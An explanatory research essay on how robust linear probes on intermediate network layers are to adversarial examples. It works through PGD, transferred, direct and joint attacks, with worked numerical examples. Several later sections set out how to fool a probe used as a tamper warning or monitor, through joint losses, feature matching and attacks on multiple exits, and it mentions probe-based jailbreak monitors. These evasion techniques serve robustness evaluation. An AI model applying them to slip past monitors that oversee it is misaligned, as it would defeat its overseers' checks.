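# Comparing the Adversarial Robustness of Probes and Full Networks

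## What does it mean to say that a probe is more robust than its network?

A neural network that classifies images works in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, called the layer's activations. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on the activations of a single layer after training the network and freezing its weights. The probe uses the network's intermediate results, and in most of the work on images it performs the same task as the network, such as identifying which of ten objects a picture shows.

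An attacker can cause either a probe or its network to make mistakes. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image it would otherwise get right. More recently, several groups have reported that probes on a network's earlier layers often still classify such images correctly, and some have concluded that the probe is more robust than the network. Whether that follows depends largely on which classifier the attacker was trying to fool.

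Probes take little compute to train and run. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes using them both to detect tampered images and as parts of a more robust classifier. Developers also want to use them as monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on the language model Claude Sonnet 4, used as a low-compute first check for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

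### Two classifiers on shared layers

Write x for an input and y for its correct label. A network with L layers computes h_1(x) from x, then h_2(x) from h_1(x), and so on up to h_L(x), from which it computes its final output f(x). A probe at layer l applies its own function g to the activations there, so its output is g(h_l(x)). Both outputs are lists of scores, one per class, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. For a linear probe,

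g(h_l(x)) = softmax(W · h_l(x) + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) sets out the standard way to train a probe. The experimenter runs labelled images through the frozen network, records the activations at layer l, and adjusts the probe's W and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the probe gives the correct class a low probability. Because training leaves the network unchanged, Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed throughout the model. The training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the same method on ResNet152, a deep image classifier, with one linear layer per probe and a single pass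 through the training data.

A probe and its network are similar in structure. The last step of an ordinary classifier is a linear map followed by a softmax, so f is much like a probe on the last hidden layer, except that its developers trained the linear map together with all the layers below. As a function of the input image, g(h_l(x)) is a complete neural network consisting of the first l layers of the original with a new linear layer on top. An attacker who can compute gradients through one can also compute them through the other.

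### What an attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker usually starts from an image x that the classifier gets right and looks for a nearby image x' that it gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand.

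For images, "nearby" is usually measured by the largest change to any single input value, called the ℓ∞ distance, and the perturbation budget ε is the limit on that distance. With ε = 8/255, each colour value may change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers still debate why such small changes can fool a network. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) recounts one explanation from earlier work, which is that an image has thousands of input values, so tiny changes that all push a neuron the same way add up to a large push.

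The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats a threat model as a precondition for any claim of robustness, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. The main distinction in attackers' knowledge is between white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and all its weights, and black-box access, where the attacker does not and can at most send it inputs and see some form of its answers. The paper recommends testing with white-box access. A classifier that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

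A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy, as *RobustBench* (2020) defines it, is the percentage that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. Leaving the image unaltered is one of the permitted changes, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. This limit can be very low for early probes. Alain and Bengio measured probes on ResNet-50, a network trained on the thousand-class ImageNet collection. Without any attack, the probe at the first block misclassified 94% of validation images, compared with 31% at the last block. The first-block probe's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 6%.

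### One step of an attack

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, promoted as the standard test for methods that rely on gradients. It repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here x_t is the altered image after t steps, L is the loss of the classifier under attack, ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input values, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the budget.

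In one step, the attacker runs the current image through the classifier and computes the loss, which is higher the less the classifier favours the correct class. The attacker then works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which has one number for each input value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number and moves every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker can ignore the sizes because the budget limits each value separately, so moving one value less than another gains nothing. Finally, the projection moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8, the red value of 120 can again rise to at most 128. If steps of 2 have brought it to 127 and the sign is positive, the next step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128.

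An attacker who takes a single step of the full size ε is using the fast gradient sign method, a much weaker attack. For PGD with a budget of 8/255 on ordinary image datasets, Carlini and colleagues expect the search to converge within a hundred steps, or a thousand at worst. Attackers commonly run the search several times, each from a random point inside the budget. The update works for any classifier with a usable gradient, so L can be the loss of f or of the probe.

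### Why a measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy covers every permitted change to an image, and there are too many to try. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. A budget of 8/255 allows each value up to 17 whole-number settings, so there are up to 17^3072 altered images, a number with about 3,780 digits. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states that exact verification is in general computationally intractable. Experimenters therefore run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly.

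Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial inputs for 500 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 40%. The 500 adversarial inputs prove that the classifier is not robust on those images. For the other 400, this attack found none with the settings used, but adversarial inputs may still exist for all of them. The true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

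If the experimenter counts an image as broken whenever any attack succeeds, adding attacks can lower the measured robustness but never raise it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that counts images this way. Certification methods give a lower bound on robustness by proving that no permitted change alters the answer on a given image, but according to *RobustBench*, they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin.

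Measured robustness exceeds true robustness by an amount that depends on the classifier. Mądry and colleagues gave some reason to expect a small gap. For each of five images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, on both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attack, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist. Evaluations of proposed defences have been much less reliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to attack them with full knowledge of how they worked. A frequent cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, in which a classifier's gradients do not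 lead to adversarial inputs that exist nearby. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports gradient masking in the evaluation of the defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan built from probes.

Measured accuracy under attack can overstate true robustness, and this tends to make a probe look better relative to its network. A direct PGD attack typically reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to around 0%, and a measured 0% is exact for the images tested because the true figure cannot be lower. If the probe's measured accuracy is 60%, its true figure may be anywhere from 0 to 60%, so the 60-point gap could be entirely due to the attack missing adversarial examples for the probe.

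### Different functions, different nearest errors

An attack is direct when the attacker optimises it against the classifier whose robustness is in question. It is transferred when the attacker optimises it against one classifier and then tries it on another. In a joint attack, a single altered input must fool both the network's output and the probe. The term "adaptive" describes how an attack is designed and can apply whichever classifier it targets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. Running PGD with default settings on a probe is therefore a direct attack but hardly an adaptive one.

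A probe is more robust than its network on a given image if the probe's nearest error lies further from that image than the network's does. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measure robustness by this distance, from an image to the closest adversarial input. The network f(x) and the probe g(h_l(x)) are different functions of the same input, so each has its own errors, and the nearest one to a given image may differ. If a probe survives an attack on f, that is therefore poor evidence of how robust the probe is. It is still a real finding about networks, because the probe shares its first l layers with f, and transferred attacks often succeed even between networks with different designs and different training data.

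A transferred attack can make a probe look more robust than its network when the probe is actually more fragile. In a toy example, an input consists of two numbers, both initially 0, and the correct answer stays the same throughout. The network errs when the first number exceeds 1, and the probe errs when the second exceeds 0.5. An attacker who targets the network with a budget of 1.1 raises the first number to 1.1 and leaves the second alone, since changing it would not help. The network is now wrong and the probe is still right, but the probe is more fragile because a change of just over 0.5 to the second number would have broken it. Under the ℓ∞ measure, which counts only the largest change to any one number, the attacker could cause both errors within the same budget by raising the first number to 1.1 and the second to 0.6.

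"The probe is more robust" can therefore stand for any of three claims:

- The probe survives attacks on the network. A transferred attack tests this.
- The probe survives attacks on itself. This takes a direct attack on the probe.
- The pair survives attacks on both, meaning that no permitted input fools network and probe at once. This takes a joint attack.

If no permitted input fools the probe, then none fools both the probe and the network, and no attack built against the network will fool the probe. But other permitted inputs may still fool a probe that resists attacks built against the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that attacks on the network's output left most of their probes largely unaffected, but when they attacked the probe on a given layer directly, its accuracy dropped to 0. They also found that attacks on early-layer probes left the late layers mostly right, so the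 same argument that makes the probe look more robust than the network could also make the network look more robust than the probe. They describe intermediate layers as robust specifically to attacks crafted against the full classifier. *Adversarially-robust probes for Deep Networks*, a workshop paper, makes a broader claim. It frames its question as one about perturbations directed at the predictions themselves and reports that probes are significantly more robust than the base network.

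Which claim matters depends on what the probe is for. A probe whose answer will replace the network's must withstand attacks on itself. If the probe is a tamper warning or a monitor, it must withstand joint attacks on the probe and the network, because an attacker gains nothing from a wrong output that sets off the alarm. Withstanding attacks on the network alone is enough only when the attacker doesn't know the probe is there, and Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to such an attacker as a bare minimum.

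Carlini and Wagner's tests of ten detection methods show how much these cases can differ. One method used a second network, trained to tell altered images from natural ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the adversarial images made against the classifier alone. When Carlini and Wagner optimised against the classifier and detector together, every attack succeeded, and the average Euclidean distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. A warning triggered whenever the probe and network disagree would be somewhat harder to evade, since the attacker would have to make both predict the same wrong class.

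## Why do attacks on a network's output leave earlier probes standing?

Most attacks on image classifiers optimise only the network's final scores. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) pointed out that this changes the classifier's answer but leaves it unclear what happens to the activations in earlier layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took up that question in August 2024. Their example is a picture of a car that an attacker alters until the network labels it a tortoise. The middle layers might then hold features of a tortoise, such as the pattern of a shell, or still hold features of a car, such as wheels and doors. Their experiments suggest that the car features remain, and are the origin of the claim that probes resist attacks that defeat their network.

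### Attacking the final output

Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, froze it and trained a linear probe at each layer. They then attacked the network's final output with a budget of 8/255, pushing each image towards a chosen wrong class, and tested all the probes on the altered images.

On unaltered images, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. On altered images, accuracy was only slightly lower through most of the network and fell sharply at the very last layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also recorded the average probability that each probe gave to the correct class and to the attacker's target class, which can reveal a gradual shift toward the target even while the probes still give the right answer. The target's probability rose only in the very last layers, so there was little sign of such a shift in earlier layers.

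The sample was only 128 attacks. If that means 128 images, as in the paper's quick evaluations, a measured accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank neighbouring layers, but precise enough to distinguish a probe that classifies most attacked images correctly from an output that misclassifies most of them.

### Attacking one layer at a time

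In a second experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked individual probes at layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53 in their numbering. They ran 512 attacks with the same budget and again measured every probe on the altered images. Accuracy fell to 0 at the attacked layer and much less at distant layers. The layers fell into roughly three groups (early, middle and late), and an attack on one group generally did not carry over to the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this "adversarial layer de-correlation".

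The full results form a square table. The entry in row i and column j, A(i, j), is the accuracy of the probe at layer j on images that the attacker altered to fool the probe at layer i. The diagonal entries, where i = j, come from direct attacks, and the rest come from transferred attacks.

The usual evidence that probes are more robust comes from a single row of this table, the one for attacks on the final output. In that row, the network's entry is near 0 and an early probe's is high. But the two entries measure different things, because the attack targets the network directly and is only transferred to the probe.

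A like-for-like comparison uses two diagonal entries, where each probe is attacked directly. At 8/255 the entries for an early probe and a late one are both 0, so they don't show which probe's nearest error is further away. Finding out would require repeating the direct attacks at smaller budgets to see which probe fails first. The table also has no entry for a joint attack, since each row comes from an attack on one probe alone.

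### Other evidence for the effect

A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, reports the same two findings. Intermediate activations still largely represent the original class when an attack fools the output, and attacks on a chosen intermediate layer have limited effect on the layers before and after it. It also uses ResNet152 models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, so it adds little evidence about other networks or data.

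Measurements that involve no probe provide better support. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) summarises earlier work that compared convolutional networks' activations for a clean image with those for its altered version. The two were typically very similar in the early layers, but in networks with no defence the similarity fell close to zero by the final layer.

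Probes that detect simple concepts, such as a colour or a shape, showed a similar pattern in a small, preliminary experiment on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The experimenters altered a picture of a lemon until a classifier built on CLIP labelled it a tomato. At the last layer of the image encoder, the output of the "ovaloid" probe fell and that of the "sphere" probe rose. At layers 0 and 6, the "sphere" probe's output did not change. When they altered the picture to be labelled a banana instead, the "yellow" probe's output stayed the same at every layer they examined, as expected, since both fruits are yellow.

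In the CLIP result, as with early probes in general, an unchanged reading is evidence of robustness only if the probe was right before the attack. A probe that cannot detect a sphere will also give a steady reading during an attack, and on unaltered images the "sphere" probes seemed to work less well in early layers than in later ones.

The damage from an attack is not always local. *LAFEAT* illustrates an attack on the 17th convolutional layer of a WideResNet, a wider variant of ResNet, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. On pictures of airplanes, the attack disrupted features throughout the model and made the final output wrong. Some of the disagreement may come from the measure, because individual channels can change a lot without changing a probe's answer. That is less likely to explain the wrong final output, which conflicts with the idea that attacks on middle layers leave late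 layers unaffected. This result suggests that how far the damage spreads depends on the network and the attack.

### Figures that depend on the target

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports that a readout built from the middle layers of a ResNet-18 was much more accurate under attack than the full network. The network, which had standard training, scored 92.24% on clean images and 4.9% under attack, while the readout scored 80.01% and 46.1%. The readout's accuracy under attack was close to the 50.74% of a ResNet-18 that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels.

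The interpretation of the 46.1% figure depends on which classifier the attacker optimised against. If the attacker targeted the standard output, the figure measures robustness to a transferred attack and is weak evidence of how the readout would fare under a direct one. Comparing it with the adversarially trained network's result would then be unfair if that network was attacked directly. If the attacker optimised against the readout, 46.1% is an upper bound on the readout's true robustness, and how tight that bound is depends on how strong the attack was.

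The same uncertainty applies to *Adversarially-robust probes for Deep Networks*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper that reports probes significantly more robust than their base network. Unlike the usual kind, these probes have parameters derived directly from the training data, from adversarial versions of those data, or from both. The abstract describes predictions that resist perturbations "directed at them", but it is unclear from the abstract whether the attacker targeted the probes or the deep network.

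The meaning of a probe's score also depends on what the adversarial training images were made to fool. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe on images that fool the base network and then tests it on more such images. A high score would show that the probe has learned to handle attacks on the base network, but not that it can handle attacks on itself.

### An example with four input values

A small linear example shows that a probe can survive an attack on its network even when the probe and the network both use every input value. The input has four values, and there are two classes. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the input values and adds an offset. The result is its margin, which is positive when the answer is correct and negative when it is wrong.

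The network has weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5) and a margin of 0.3 on this input. The probe has weights (1, −2, 1, 2) and a margin of 0.5. The attacker may change each value by at most ε = 0.1.

To attack the network, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. The change is therefore (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1), and the network's margin falls by

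0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.45

from 0.3 to −0.15, so the network is now wrong. The effect of the same change on the probe's margin is

−0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.

Two of the four changes lower the probe's margin and the other two raise it by the same total amount, so the margin stays at 0.5. It would stay at 0.5 even if the attacker made all four changes ten times larger, so testing this probe with transferred attacks would reveal no limit to its robustness.

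An attacker who targets the probe uses the signs of the probe's weights instead and makes the change (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The probe's margin falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so the probe is wrong. The network's margin falls only from 0.3 to 0.25, so this time the network is right.

| Attack | Budget | Network's margin | Probe's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| On the network | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
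| On the probe | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The last two rows form a small attack-by-probe table. Both direct attacks succeed and both transferred attacks fail, as they did between distant layers of the ResNet152.

For a linear classifier, the budget needed to cause an error has an exact formula. Changing one value by ε can lower the margin by at most ε times the size of that value's weight. Changing all of them in the worst direction lowers it by ε times the sum of those sizes. The margin therefore reaches zero at

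smallest budget = margin / sum of absolute weights.

This is 0.3 / 4.5, or about 0.067, for the network and 0.5 / 6, or about 0.083, for the probe. A budget slightly above either figure is enough to cause the corresponding error. The probe is more robust than the network on this input, but only by a quarter.

Fooling both with one input takes a larger budget, because the two attacks push the second and third values in opposite directions. Adding the two classifiers together gives the minimum budget, since both margins can reach zero only if their sum does. The summed classifier has a margin of 0.8 and weights (3, −1, 0, 2.5), whose absolute values add up to 6.5, so the minimum is 0.8 / 6.5, or about 0.123.

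That budget is also enough to bring both margins to zero. The attacker lowers the first and fourth values by 0.123, raises the second by 0.123 and raises the third by about 0.115. The two goals conflict over the third value, since raising it reduces the network's margin but increases the probe's, so the attacker chooses the one amount that works for both.

### From four values to a deep network

Exact cancellation comes from the chosen numbers, but partial cancellation becomes more common as the number of input values grows. Suppose two linear classifiers each have 3,072 weights, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. The weights are all the same size, with random signs that are unrelated between the two classifiers. In a direct attack, the effects of all 3,072 changes to the input add up. When the attack is transferred to the other classifier, some changes help and others hurt, which typically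 leaves a net effect equal to that of about √3072, or 55, helpful changes. The transferred attack is therefore about 55 times weaker than a direct one with the same budget.

A probe and its network share their first l layers, so a small change δ to the image moves the activations at layer l identically for both classifiers. This movement is roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix of rates at which each activation at layer l changes with each input value. The probe's margin then changes by b · Jδ, where b comes from the probe's weights. The network's margin changes by a · Jδ, where a measures how the remaining layers respond to each activation. An attack on the network chooses δ to make a · Jδ as harmful as possible, and this choice does not depend on b.

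This probably explains much of why the damage appears near the end of the network. At the last hidden layer, the probe and the network's final step are both linear maps trained on the same activations for the same task, so a and b are likely to be similar and an attack on one will usually hurt the other. In earlier layers, a reflects everything the later layers do, while b reflects what a single linear map can extract at that point, so there is less reason to expect them to be similar.

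A probe can also stay accurate under attack in two ways, which can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. The activations at its layer may hardly move, which fits the high similarity that researchers have measured in early layers, or they may move a long way in directions that have little effect on the probe.

Neither implies that the activations are hard to change when an attacker targets them. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) attacked the internal layers directly in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They made imperceptible changes to an image that caused its internal activations to closely resemble those of a different natural image. So an early layer's activations may change little during an attack on the output only because the attacker had no reason to change them.

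### What a surviving probe can be used for

Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose two uses, a warning of tampering and a more robust classifier, and they call the classifier strictly harder to achieve. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* later re-tested the classifier they built.

The warning is the better supported of the two. If an attack on the output changes the network's answer but not an earlier probe's, the disagreement is a sign that someone has altered the image. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) builds a detector on the related assumption that an attack produces large shifts at only a few critical layers. The detector looks for inconsistencies between successive layers and needs no external set of reference examples.

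An attacker who knows about such a detector can try to evade it. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) notes that many earlier detectors are fixed functions of the network's activations, so an attacker can add them to the attack's objective. Its method picks sparse combinations of activations at random, which it says gives "some protection" against this.

How much an informed attacker gains depends on the budget. In the four-value example, an attacker with full knowledge and a budget of 0.1 can fool the network or the probe but not both, so a warning triggered by disagreement between them would catch every successful attack on the network. At a budget of 0.13, the same attacker can fool both at once without triggering the warning. The threshold is 0.123, and finding it requires attacking the network and probe jointly, because attacks on the network alone produce the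 same disagreement at both budgets.

False alarms also limit the choice of layer. The share of clean images on which a network and a probe disagree is at least the difference between their clean accuracies. The ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 92.24% and its middle-layer readout has 80.01%, so they disagree on at least 12% of clean images. Very early probes raise far more false alarms. The accuracies of Alain and Bengio's first-block and last-block probes differ by 63 percentage points, so those two disagree on at least 63% of clean images. The layers that an attack on the output disturbs least tend to have the least accurate probes, so a practical warning needs either an intermediate layer or a more selective trigger than disagreement alone.

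In the four-value example, replacing the network's answer with the probe's would raise the smallest successful attack budget only from 0.067 to 0.083. Testing the probe with the transferred attack would not reveal the 0.083 limit, because that attack leaves the probe's margin at 0.5 at any budget.

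## How is an attack aimed at the probe itself?

An attacker can target a probe directly by using the same PGD update as for the network, but with the probe's loss in place of the network's. The attack doesn't use the layers above l. Its result depends heavily on the choice of loss and on how thoroughly the attacker searches.

### From the probe's loss back to the pixels

The attacker runs the image through the frozen layers and the probe to get the class scores, z = W · h_l(x) + b, and from them the softmax probabilities p. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss with respect to the image is

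∇L = Jᵀ · Wᵀ · (p − e_y)

Here e_y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, J is again the matrix of rates at which the activations at layer l change with the input values, and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix.

The calculation runs from right to left. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the probe gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Then p − e_y is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so the loss rises if the first score falls or either of the others rises. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives the effect of each activation on the loss, and multiplying by Jᵀ gives the effect of each pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image and a layer with 65,536 activations, J would have about 200 million entries, so software never writes it out in full and instead backpropagates through one layer at a time. The attacker then keeps only the signs of the result, takes a step, projects the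 image back into the budget and repeats the calculation, because J and p both change with the image.

Freezing the network doesn't prevent this attack, because it only stops training from changing the weights. The activations still depend on the pixels, and J measures that dependence. Experimenters often train probes on stored activations, which contain no record of how the network computed them from the image, so an attack has to start from the pixels and run the frozen layers again with gradient tracking switched on for the input. If the code switches tracking off in those layers to save memory, no gradient reaches the image.

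### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy is the usual starting point, and the main alternative is a margin loss. With several classes, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the attacker tries to lower it. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2020) gives the version from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, which has a floor so that the attacker gains nothing by making a wrong answer more wrong.

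Cross-entropy and the margin loss normally produce the same PGD steps for a two-class linear probe that still classifies the input correctly. This is because p − e_y is always a positive multiple of (−1, 1) when the correct class comes first, and PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient. With more classes, the losses differ because cross-entropy weights all the wrong classes by their probabilities, while the margin loss uses only the highest-scoring wrong class.

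The two losses also differ when the classifier is extremely confident. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence whose highest score tended to be near 0 while the rest were near −200. The probability of a class 200 points behind is about 10^−87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If the top class is the correct one, p − e_y is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. The gradient of the margin loss does not contain p, so it does not vanish for this reason.

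Rounding was only part of the problem with that defence, since dividing the scores by a large constant lowered its accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The defence classified an image by finding which of several fixed points was closest to the image's features. Tramèr and colleagues therefore directly minimised the distance from the features to the point for each wrong class in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

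A targeted attack aims for one specific wrong class. This is harder to satisfy than causing any error, but the search is sometimes easier because the goal stays fixed. Any wrong answer counts against robust accuracy, so the attacker can target each wrong class in turn and keep whichever attempt succeeds. This is called a multi-targeted attack.

Another case from Tramèr and colleagues shows roughly how much each choice contributes. An ensemble defence had a reported accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues brought this below 20% by removing some numerically unstable output steps and switching to a margin loss. They then brought it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and accepting any image along the way that fooled the classifier, even if the final one did not.

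### Steps, restarts and starting points

An attack with the right loss can still stop too early. In its developers' reported tests, a different ensemble defence had 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 against an attack of ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget. Ten steps of that size can move a pixel value by at most the budget, so an attack that starts near one edge of the permitted range can't reach the other.

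Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, and more steps made no further difference. Running the attack three times on each image brought accuracy down to 7%. They attacked the remaining images with a different method, which starts from a misclassified image well outside the budget and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. That reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repeats reduced it to 0%.

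A search can also converge without finding the adversarial examples that exist. Fang and colleagues tested a WideResNet trained with GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives some images more weight than others. Its accuracy was 61.06% after 20 PGD steps and 61.10% after 100, so a longer search appeared pointless. AutoAttack reduced it to 40.41%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains that AutoAttack combines two other attacks with two versions of PGD, which use different losses, adjust the step size during the search and add momentum. For a probe, too, a flat curve of accuracy against steps is evidence only that one search has converged, so the attacker should still try another loss or method.

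The attacker can also start from an image that already fools the network. If it also fools the probe, it counts as a success. If not, the attacker can run PGD on the probe from that image, which may reach a region that random starts miss. Counting both kinds of success guarantees that the probe's measured accuracy is no higher under direct attack than under the transferred attack. The direct search is still necessary because even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues.

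### Fooling the probe and the network together

When the probe is a monitor, the attacker needs one image that defeats both classifiers. The simplest objective is a weighted sum of their losses:

L_joint = λ₁ · L(f(x'), y) + λ₂ · L(g(h_l(x')), y)

The attacker runs PGD on L_joint as before. The gradient at layer l is the sum of the gradients from the probe and the rest of the network, and a single backward pass propagates this sum to the pixels.

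The sum of the two losses can rise without bringing the attacker closer to success. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attack can keep making the network more wrong while the probe stays right. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a "consistent" loss, one where a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Changing the weights sometimes helps. In the four-value example with a budget of 0.13, equal weights leave the network right, but weighting the network's loss slightly more fools both.

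The other approach is to attack whichever classifier is still right at each step, or the one with the larger margin if both are right. This amounts to lowering the larger of the two margins, which is negative exactly when both classifiers are wrong. The attacker no longer has to choose weights, and the attack doesn't keep targeting a classifier it has already fooled while the other is still right. But the search can stall when a step against one classifier undoes part of the last step against the other. This happens in the four-value example too, with sign-only steps from the original input.

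The weighted sum is a reasonable first attempt, and the natural choice if the system averages the two classifiers' scores. If the attack keeps producing images that badly fool one classifier but not the other, the attacker should switch to the second approach. A theoretically flawed loss may be good enough. Against an ensemble of three networks that decided by majority vote, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three sets of probabilities, although fooling two networks would have been enough. This reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better loss.

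If the alarm goes off whenever the probe and network disagree, an attack must make both give the same wrong answer. The attacker can choose a wrong class in advance and push both classifiers towards it. Pushing the probe towards the network's current answer would at first push it towards the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues used an equivalent attack on a speech recogniser whose detector compared the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. They pushed both transcripts towards a fixed target phrase, with equal weights, and succeeded every time. The median change to the audio was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector.

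Matching features offers a way to fool both classifiers without combining their losses. The attacker picks an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimises

‖h_l(x') − h_l(x_t)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two images' activations at layer l. If the activations matched exactly, the probe would give the same answer for both images. So would the network, provided that it computes everything above layer l from those activations alone.

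Tramèr and colleagues used this attack on a classifier that, like a probe, took its input from an intermediate layer of a pretrained network, VGG. The classifier was more elaborate than a linear probe, with several generative models and a detector for unusual outputs. An earlier version of the attack, which matched the classifier's decoded scores, fooled both the classifier and the detector at once in 99% of attempts. Matching the VGG features directly was simpler and always succeeded. A failed match is weaker evidence about a probe's robustness than a successful one, because an image can fool the probe without having activations similar to those of another class. Matching is also harder in adversarially trained networks.

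### Several probes at once

Some image networks have exits, which are small classifiers attached at several depths so that the network can classify easy images without running every layer. Exits resemble probes, except that developers train them together with the network instead of adding them to a frozen one. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) built such networks and worked out how to attack them. Their system uses the answer from the earliest exit that is confident enough, so an attack that fools one exit may fail because a different exit answers.

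They tested three kinds of attack:

- A single attack raises the loss of one exit.
- An average attack raises the mean loss over all exits.
- A max-average attack first makes a separate image against each exit, then keeps the one that gives the highest mean loss.

Their ResNet-38 had six early exits and a final output, so there were seven single attacks and nine attacks in all. They trained one version on clean images and three others partly on attacked images, each with a different attack. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps.

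| Attack used in the test | Clean training | Trained on attacks on the final output | Trained on average attacks | Trained on max-average attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 83.74% | 82.42% | 83.79% |
| On exit 1 | 0.12% | 12.02% | 71.56% | 69.71% |
| On exit 2 | 0.01% | 5.58% | 66.67% | 63.11% |
| On the final output | 0.13% | 42.74% | 47.52% | 49.82% |
| Average | 0.01% | 9.14% | 42.09% | 43.32% |
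| Max-average | 0.01% | 7.15% | 40.53% | 43.43% |
| Lowest of all nine | 0.01% | 5.58% | 40.53% | 43.32% |

The version trained on attacks on the final output appears to be 42.74% accurate if the tester attacks only that output, but an attack on the second exit lowers its accuracy to 5.58%. The same attack leaves the version trained on average attacks at 66.67% accuracy, and the max-average attack is the strongest against that version. No single objective was best against every version, so a tester with several probes has to try every objective.

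Hu and colleagues call the lowest of the nine accuracies the worst case, but the true worst-case accuracy may be lower. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, accuracy is 50% under each, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image breaks them all. The tester should therefore count an image as broken if any of the nine attacks succeeds on it.

The clean-training column also complicates the claim that early classifiers stay accurate when an attack targets the output. Attacking only the final output reduced the whole system's accuracy to 0.13%, even though early exits could have supplied the prediction. Training the exits and the network together may have made their errors more alike. Some early exits may also have stayed correct but lost confidence, so that the image passed to a later exit that was wrong. The whole system's accuracy is not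 enough to distinguish between these explanations.

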